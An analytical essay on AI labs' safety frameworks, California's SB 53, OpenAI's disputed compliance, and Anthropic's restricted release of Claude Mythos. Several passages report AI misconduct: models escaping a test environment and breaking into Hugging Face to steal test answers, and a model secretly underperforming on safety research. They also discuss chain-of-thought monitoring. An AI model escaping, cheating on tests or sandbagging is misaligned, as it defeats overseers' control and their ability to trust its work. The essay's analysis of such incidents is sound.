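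The pattern fits that explanation but does not establish it. The universities had no chatbot to sell, yet their figure was only 6%. The researchers offer another reason that applies to both groups: companies hold the records of how people use their products, and outsiders can rarely see them. Safety and reliability made up about 18% of the companies' research and 13% of the universities' by the paper's unadjusted counts, so companies were not neglecting safety in general. The study also left out system cards, and its keyword search could not find unpublished company research.

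### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

A safety framework adds promises about the future to the test results. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. The policy set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time.

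Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause dangerous AI development. The table compares this version with the earlier ones. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* includes the original wording on pausing.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
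|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" | Stronger safeguards become recommendations for the industry, and "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Competitors with weaker safeguards | From the second version, Anthropic might lower its own | Anthropic starts with fewer commitments and adds to them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead |
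| Protection against theft by hostile states | Required at a higher level of capability | Recommended for the industry |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required |
| Public reporting | System cards | System cards, a list of safety goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which each company would accept a restriction if the others did but would lose by accepting it alone. It argued that if careful developers paused, careless ones would set the pace. The company also said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, that the US government had shown little interest in regulation, and that one company could not meet the highest security standards without government help. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as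 quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The argument about careless developers depends on two facts that Anthropic did not measure. Suppose that it has 25% of all AI use, and that its competitors' models are twice as risky for the same amount of use. (Both figures are invented.) If Anthropic's risk per unit of use is 1, the total is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.75.

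If Anthropic withdraws its models and every customer moves to a competitor, the total rises to 2. If only half of them move, it stays at 1.75, and if fewer than half move, it falls and withdrawing makes the world safer. The case against pausing is also weaker if Anthropic's models are no safer than the others, and Anthropic's own claim that they are safer is weak evidence. The calculation leaves out Anthropic's other argument, that a company that falls behind loses influence and the ability to do safety research on the strongest models.

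Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige the company to buy very expensive safeguards or stop work. This gave the company an incentive to conclude that its models had not crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund give as one justification for the policy change that removing this penalty could make Anthropic's risk assessments more honest.

Williams and Freund were critical of Anthropic's policy at first and became more favourable as they studied it. They think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a promise it would not follow. But they warn that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to black out in its Risk Reports.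 It has to bring in an outside reviewer only if a model is extremely capable and the public report has significant omissions. Williams and Freund add that if regulation is the real solution, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

The clearest distortion came before Anthropic changed its policy. A footnote in the earlier policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Many people nevertheless believed the pledge to pause was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. Until the change, Anthropic had a reputation as a company that would pause. The change was still hurting that reputation nine months later, when the organisers of a Center for AI Safety statement against the company cited it.

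It is difficult to tell whether competition or revenue drove the decision, because a pause would have hurt both Anthropic's competitive position and its revenue. The company admitted in the new policy that the situation it feared, pausing while others raced ahead, had "not yet arisen". It still promises to delay a highly capable model when it has a clear lead, or when all its leading competitors have strong safeguards. Keeping that promise to its own disadvantage would be good evidence for the stated reason. But to conclude that it has a clear lead, it would need "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up, and it concedes that it will often lack enough information to apply such tests. In April it clarified that it remains as free as any other company to pause whenever it thinks fit.

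### What competitors' frameworks allow

Like Anthropic, OpenAI left itself an exception to its safety commitments. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

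Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was looser. Google wrote that some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry adopts them. It described those safeguards as recommendations and said its own adoption might depend on what others did. Anthropic reached a similar position a year later. In its framework of the same month as Google's, Meta assessed whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a danger that another company's model already posed might not count.

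OpenAI's clause is the easiest for outsiders to check because the company must announce when it uses it. Even so, a company that only has to be safer than its least careful competitor can lower its standards a long way. Once one developer relaxes its safeguards, the clauses also allow the others to relax theirs, and each of them can truthfully say that it did not go first.

A panel of seven outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, was harsher in July 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the panel found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed commitments to pause, which it called "moving the goalposts".

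The panel graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The ranking is less informative than the finding about pauses. The reviewers relied largely on public policies and disclosures, plus a survey that only five of the nine companies completed. A company that publishes a lot will therefore tend to rank above one that takes the same precautions but publishes less. Several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, which may have lowered the grades overall but explains the differences between companies less well. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers add the safety controls themselves.

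### California makes the promises enforceable

Until recently, a company that broke its own safety framework risked only criticism. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Chae and colleagues' study of model cards. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. A system card containing these assessments meets the reporting requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Every three months, the largest developers must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

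The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

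*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's models, its management of that risk, and its compliance with its own framework. The law exempts statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Workado had no such defence under federal advertising law, so SB 53 is weaker than that law against a company that sincerely believes its own claims.

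One commenter on the post feared that companies would respond by saying as little as possible about catastrophic risk. Companies can do this in interviews, but not in the reports the law requires.

California's SB 53 is weakest on enforcement. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California Legislature analysis. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defends the law as a first step that produces evidence for later rules, but agrees that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

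The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes, so a large developer probably worries more about bad publicity and discovery of internal records than about the fine.

The law holds companies to rules they write themselves, which also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI now have legal compliance documents separate from their better-known safety policies. This may simply keep legal details out of a technical policy, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to know which promises the state can enforce.

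### Did OpenAI break its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex?

The law's first public test came within weeks, when the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) explains that the safeguards address behaviour by the model such as deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said the model's High rating for cybersecurity was enough to require these safeguards.

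OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had concluded from tests and the judgment of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. It said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

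That last statement matters more than ordinary public relations because the law covers false claims about compliance. The clarification is harder to defend, since OpenAI could have amended the framework beforehand but instead explained the narrower reading in the document announcing the model it applied to. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the original wording was ambiguous.

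It is also unclear whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure this ability and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. A good score on such a benchmark doesn't prove long-range autonomy as OpenAI meant it, but it makes a confident denial of that ability harder to accept.

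The dispute became more serious in July, when OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models reportedly worked independently for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that OpenAI could no longer use the lack of autonomy as a reason to omit the safeguards. He is right about the newer models, but their behaviour does not resolve the dispute because it does not show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do five months earlier.

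Several experts told Nolan that the models also appeared to have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed with the experts but acknowledged a possible loophole, because the definition of "Critical" refers to finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the break-in may not have demonstrated the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the rating and promised a technical report.

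By September the Midas Project was alleging at least three violations. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the most straightforward one. In May, to satisfy SB 53, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework that promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control, and again said it was confident it had complied.

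This allegation is stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because anyone can check it by looking for the tiers in the system cards, without having to measure autonomy. OpenAI could still argue that it assigned the tiers privately and that the framework did not require it to publish them, but Forlini reports no such explanation from the company.

In February, California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, but the formal investigation concerns the Hugging Face incident, not GPT-5.3-Codex, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026). The allegation about that model therefore remains unproven. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face incident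 may fall outside SB 53. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company may have changed its mind, but after such an incident it also had good reason to help shape the tougher rules that were likely to follow.

### Who may tell outsiders about safety problems

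If companies write their own safety reports, outside evaluators and employees are an important check on them. In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that one of them had been the company's contact with the evaluators METR and Redwood Research for reviews of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

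The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

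In November OpenAI reported that one of its models had secretly done worse work on safety research. The disclosure was against the company's interest because it gave customers and regulators a reason to trust its models less.

The disclosure is good evidence that OpenAI does not suppress everything unfavourable, but a company can publish damaging findings when it chooses and still punish employees who share information without permission. The disclosure cannot show whether the three fired researchers broke a reasonable confidentiality rule or told METR something the company wanted to withhold. The messages they sent and the procedures in force at the time could show which.

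SB 53 may not protect employees who report critical risks to a private evaluator such as METR. As protected recipients, the California Legislature's analysis lists only the Attorney General, federal authorities, and the employees' managers or colleagues with the power to investigate.

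## Claude Mythos: a model described as too dangerous to release

Companies usually use safety reports to argue that a model is safe enough to release, but occasionally a company withholds a model and warns that it is dangerous. OpenAI did so in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user typed and write passable news stories. OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam, but it published a version less than a tenth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy of the full model.

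Critics of Anthropic often cite this episode, partly because several people who worked on OpenAI's announcement later founded Anthropic. It is poor evidence of a commercial motive because OpenAI had no product to sell when it made the decision, although it set up a for-profit arm the next month and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The absence of misuse could mean either that OpenAI exaggerated the danger or that the delay helped.

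### What Anthropic withheld, and why

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would limit access to Claude Mythos Preview. The decision involved far more money and a more specific danger. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

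Anthropic gave three reasons. It said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Other developers, some of whom might be less careful, would soon have similar models, so defenders needed a head start. Anthropic also did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs.

Other people summarized Anthropic's position as "too dangerous to release." Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it wanted customers to be able to use models of the same class at scale once it had the safeguards. It intended to try those safeguards first on a less risky Opus model.

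A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way of using it. Anthropic claimed a leap in both finding vulnerabilities and building exploits, but its researchers stressed the exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the company's older Claude Opus 4.6 built working exploits for a set of already fixed Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) called this ability "one of our primary motivations" for the limited release.

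### What outsiders found when they tested the model

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos Preview, including some in which a model has to break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

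AISI also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the first simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be luck, so the second simulation is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

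The simulations were easier than real attacks in several ways. Nobody was defending the networks, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI also expected the model to perform better with more computing power, so it may be more capable than the tests showed.

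*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI considered Mythos Preview much better at building exploits. It said that people who saw no difference had often compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or used benchmarks where both models already scored close to the maximum.

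The index is less independent of Anthropic than it looks. Epoch AI attributes much of the jump to four sources: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulations and a benchmark that Anthropic created. Anthropic, whose model did best, says it also supported the development of ExploitGym and ExploitBench. Supporting a benchmark does not mean controlling its results, and the findings from AISI's simulations, the only one of the four sources that Anthropic did not help develop, agree with the others.

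Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding vulnerabilities. The number of serious vulnerabilities entered in a public register for 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, and organisations that search harder will find more flaws with any tool. The start-up AISLE reported that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. That is a weaker achievement than finding them, because someone had already established that the flaws existed.

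The result was especially modest for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, where Mythos Preview found one new vulnerability, of low severity. Developers had already checked curl's code with several AI tools. The result shows that those tools had left little to find, but it doesn't show how the model performs on neglected code. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model found more advanced kinds of problems than earlier tools had. He also noted few false alarms, which Epoch AI thinks may be the model's main practical advantage in finding flaws, because people have to check every report.

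XBOW, which tests its customers' security by attacking their systems, reached a similar verdict. It found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. But XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results at a lower estimated running cost.

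Individual discoveries are easier to verify than the model's overall ability. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The developer Simon Willison traced the fix in OpenBSD's public records and found that the surrounding code was that old (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). He thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to build buzz, but that the caution was justified this time.

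Together, these tests support Anthropic's claim about exploits well. They support its claim about finding flaws less strongly, although the largest numbers in Anthropic's publicity were about flaws.

### From 23,019 candidates to a few hundred fixes

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 22, 2026) reported that the model had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Claude rated 6,202 of the vulnerabilities as high or critical severity. Outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had carefully assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. Of those 1,752, they judged 90.6% to be real and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical.

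The table tracks these serious flaws through to repair. It also includes figures from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard, as updated on November 2. The dashboard figures cover flaws of every severity, including those that other Claude models found.

| Stage | May 22, serious flaws only | November 2, all severities |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
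| Judged to be real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 | – |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched (repaired) | 75 | 629 |

Not every report went through every stage, because some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports without checking them first. By May, Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports, a total that Coopersmith (2026) relayed to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Of these, 1,129 (about 70%) were unchecked. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone directly from Anthropic to maintainers and could include false alarms.

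From the May results, Anthropic estimated that its existing candidates included nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. People had assessed 1,752 candidates and found 62.4% of them serious, and the estimate assumes the same rate for the 4,450 not yet assessed. The rate among those may well be lower, because Anthropic's policy was to send the worst-looking flaws for review first. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that contractors agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. If that level of agreement had held for the 1,752, far more than 62.4% would have turned out to be serious. Anthropic's original claim of "thousands" of serious flaws still looks believable, given that people had confirmed more than 1,000 in open-source code alone by May.

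Claude's severity ratings look less reliable when compared with those of software maintainers. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, audited Anthropic's public ledger of findings in September. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers know whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, which may explain much of the gap. These findings are not typical of everything the model found, since Claude rated only about 27% of all its candidates in May as serious.

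Garrity counted 202 fixed findings in the ledger and 245 that Anthropic had withdrawn. VulnCheck is paid to advise companies on which vulnerabilities deserve attention, so it benefits if people believe that most AI discoveries don't matter. But the count used Anthropic's published data, so anyone can repeat it.

Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported 217 fixes, only 15 more than before, and called the numbers damning. Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patches on the same date. The reason for the difference is unclear, and Anthropic's progress is hard to judge when it publishes two such different totals. VulnCheck also divided the fixes by all 37,966 candidates, which is unfair to the maintainers, who cannot fix flaws they haven't been told about. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had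 reported if the total is 629, and about 4% if it is 217.

VulnCheck probably misread another figure. The ledger's duplicates rose from two to more than 1,650, which Garrity took to mean that other people were finding the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. That definition answers his objection, but duplicates make up more than a fifth of the ledger, so the headline total of 37,966 may count many flaws more than once.

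Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2% has a similar weakness. It is the share of assessed findings that describe a real bug, including duplicates and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because no attacker could normally reach them. A reader could easily take it for the share that were new and worth fixing. Anthropic does publish the definition, and it describes the number of patches as a more reliable measure of impact.

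Human checking remained the bottleneck. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that in October Anthropic introduced a scanner that lets maintainers request findings and check them themselves. Curl then received 45 reports. Stenberg rejected 19 of the first 34 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had nine left to assess. About a quarter of the reports he had decided on described a real vulnerability, far below 94.2%. One very well-tested project cannot establish a typical rate, but the contrast suggests that much of the quality of the earlier reports came from the people who filtered them.

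Anthropic's largest figure is the hardest to check. In October it said Glasswing's partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The number came from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate depends on respondents being similar to non-respondents, but organisations that found many flaws may have been more willing to reply. Much of the partners' software is private, so outsiders cannot count the flaws as Garrity did with the open-source ledger.

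In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to this kind of secrecy in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026). He called the project "a fantastic PR move", noted that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and said that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, since attackers could use them. It also published a digital fingerprint of each finding so that people could later confirm that it had not changed the description, but a fingerprint cannot show that a flaw is real or serious. Anthropic has since published details of many repaired flaws, which weakens Schneier's objection for open-source software but not for the partners' figures.

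Schneier also wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. One of his readers pointed out that he could not know this without the data he said was missing. Epoch AI concluded a few days later that the size of the improvement was unclear, which fits the evidence better.

VulnCheck adds that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 registered vulnerabilities it traces to Anthropic. This is weak evidence about whether the danger was real, because few attacks would be expected either if Anthropic exaggerated or if maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them.

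### What each explanation predicts

The model's capability makes Anthropic's stated reason for withholding it possible but doesn't show that it was the actual one. Critics have proposed three other reasons: Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the model widely, wanted publicity, or was giving its largest customers an advantage. The table lists what we would expect to see if each reason were true.

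| Explanation | Price | Choice of partners | Wider release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | No clear prediction | Organisations whose software many people rely on, including some that cannot pay | Once safeguards exist, with risky uses still blocked |
| Scarce computing power | High, then lower as the model becomes cheaper to run | The customers who pay most | When new chips arrive or running costs fall |
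| Publicity | No clear prediction | Famous names | Soon, while people are still interested |
| Advantage for large customers | High enough to keep small ones out | The largest customers | Late, so that the advantage lasts |
| **What Anthropic did** | $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, after free credits; $10 and $50 for the June models | Large technology companies, a bank and open-source groups; about 150 more organisations in June | After two months, with filters; a version without them stayed restricted |

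The best evidence for the computing explanation comes from Anthropic itself. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft of the launch announcement, which described the model as expensive to run and not ready for general release. Anthropic also warned about cybersecurity in the draft. The Decoder quotes two further passages, in which Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it wanted to make the model "much more efficient before any general release".

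The April announcement gave missing safeguards as the only obstacle to wider use, and Anthropic later said that safety alone had motivated the restriction. That claim is hard to accept without qualification, because a draft its staff wrote a month before the announcement also gave running costs as a reason to wait. Drafts change, and Anthropic may have become more worried as it tested the model. But even if the safety reason was true, the announcement omitted another that Anthropic had been prepared to publish.

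The prices also fit this explanation. At $25 and $125, Mythos Preview cost five times as much as an Opus model. The models that Anthropic released in June cost 60% less than the Preview, as one would expect if it had made them cheaper to run. The free credits are weaker evidence against a shortage than they seem. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $30 billion by April, or about $82 million a day, so $100 million of usage was worth a little more than one day's sales. A company that was already rationing Claude through usage limits could provide that amount more easily than it could support a general release.

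The choice of partners is consistent both with the model being dangerous and with Anthropic favouring certain companies. Flaws in Apple's or Microsoft's software affect enormous numbers of people. CyberScoop reports that about 150 organisations from 15 countries joined later, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also included the Linux Foundation and maintainers who could never afford $125 per million tokens, as a defensive programme would need to, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

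But companies that run critical software also tend to be valuable customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude through their cloud services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, also launch partners, sell security products, and they received a tool that their smaller competitors could not buy. After the free credits ran out, the partners would pay full price for a model they had built into their work. The early access was worth money to both sides, whether or not Anthropic chose the partners for that purpose. In May, The Decoder wrote that the European Union apparently had no access, which is odd for a plan to protect the world's critical software.

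The June release is better evidence of why Anthropic restricted access. On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5 with added filters. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in The Batch, lists the same price for both. Anyone could use Fable 5, but only selected partners could use Mythos 5. A shortage of chips cannot explain this difference, because the two cost about the same to run. Fear of misuse can explain it, whether Anthropic was worried about the victims, its legal liability or how governments would react. Some of the filters also limited work on building AI, which protected Anthropic from competitors, but the cybersecurity filters had no such obvious benefit.

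In October Anthropic moved further in this direction by introducing three levels of access for security professionals, based on their work. In its own tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 simulated attack tasks, the safeguards blocked all 50 for an ordinary user, 46 for an organisation with the defensive level and none for one authorised to test systems by attacking them. Glasswing's existing members moved to the level with the fewest safeguards, so they kept their privileged position.

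These later choices are good evidence that misuse mattered to Anthropic by June, but weaker evidence that it did in April, when withholding the model from general release would have served both purposes. Anthropic made its deal for SpaceX's chips in May, so new computing power, lower running costs and new safeguards all arrived within about a month. The timing of the release cannot show which of them Anthropic had been waiting for.

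### "Scare, hype, release"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, took the June release as proof that the warning had been a sales technique. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he wrote that Anthropic "tacked some guardrails on, and pushed it out the door" two months after panicking the world. He noted that the company's valuation had risen sharply in the meantime and that the release came just as customers were beginning to limit their spending on AI. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had all signed OpenAI's post about GPT-2 before they founded Anthropic, and in his view they had been using the same "scare, hype, release" strategy for seven years.

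Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery that he understood why cynics saw Anthropic's warnings as marketing, given how soon Fable 5 followed, though he also found the model extremely impressive.

One reply is that the product had changed. Anthropic had said in April that it would release models of this class once it had safeguards, and in June it released one with safeguards. The Batch considered it reasonable to split the model into a restricted version and a guarded one while security teams continued their work. Marcus's pattern also fits an honest company, which would warn people about a model it thought dangerous, attract attention by doing so, and release the model after making it safer. The sequence is about equally likely whether or not the warnings are sincere, so the fact that it has happened twice does not help to settle the question.

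Fable 5's filters seem too restrictive to have been only for show. *Behold Mythos!* reports that they stopped the model from answering questions about whole subjects, such as biology and chemistry, and that Anthropic itself warned they could restrict the model when they shouldn't. If Anthropic had only wanted to look cautious, it could have chosen filters that its customers rarely noticed.

Other facts count against the reply. On May 22 Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Eighteen days later it launched Fable 5. Anthropic had said in the same update that it expected to be ready "in the near future", so its engineers may already have been close, but it would need to publish dated test results to show what had changed. The US government evidently wasn't satisfied, since it issued an order against both new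 models in June.

The head start for defenders had also been short. By late May maintainers had patched only 75 of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Partners that control their own software moved faster. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities while testing the model. If Anthropic was relying on repairs to make a wider release safe, it released the model too early. It can still argue that the filters, not the repairs, made Fable 5 safe enough, and that waiting longer would have gained little once rivals had similar models.

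The decision undoubtedly brought Anthropic publicity, and the company listed its shares seven months later, but a sincere warning would have brought publicity too. The tests by AISI and Epoch AI are strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic invented the danger, but almost no evidence about why it withheld the model, because it would have had the same powerful model in April whether it was worried about attacks or short of chips. Anthropic's forecasts of what a general release would have cost to run, and its discussions of whether it could have met the demand, would be much more informative. If they showed that it had enough chips and still chose to wait, the stated reason would look far stronger.

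## Restrictions that also hold back competitors: Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI o1

Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos Preview. Other restrictions cost a company very little and protect it from competitors, so a company that cared only about safety and one that cared only about money might adopt the same rule. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 model in September 2024 and openly listed competitive advantage among its reasons. In June 2026 Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 give weaker help to people building advanced language models, without telling them when it did so, and justified this mainly on safety grounds. No public evidence shows that either company's safety reason was false. But Anthropic's launch post misled readers about the restriction, and the company now gives developers only commercial reasons for it.

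### OpenAI's reasons for hiding o1's reasoning

OpenAI trained o1 to write out its reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before answering a problem. ChatGPT users could read only a model-written summary of this reasoning. Developers who built o1 into their own products paid for every token of the reasoning but received neither the reasoning nor the summary, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*.

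OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives the most space to monitoring. If the chain of thought accurately records how a model reaches its answer, staff can check it for signs of problems such as the model manipulating a user. OpenAI argued that this works only if the model is free to write anything, so the company could not train the chain of thought to follow its content rules or to please users. A model that learns not to write down a bad plan may still carry it out. But reasoning without this training can contain material that OpenAI does not want customers to read, so the company did not show it to them.

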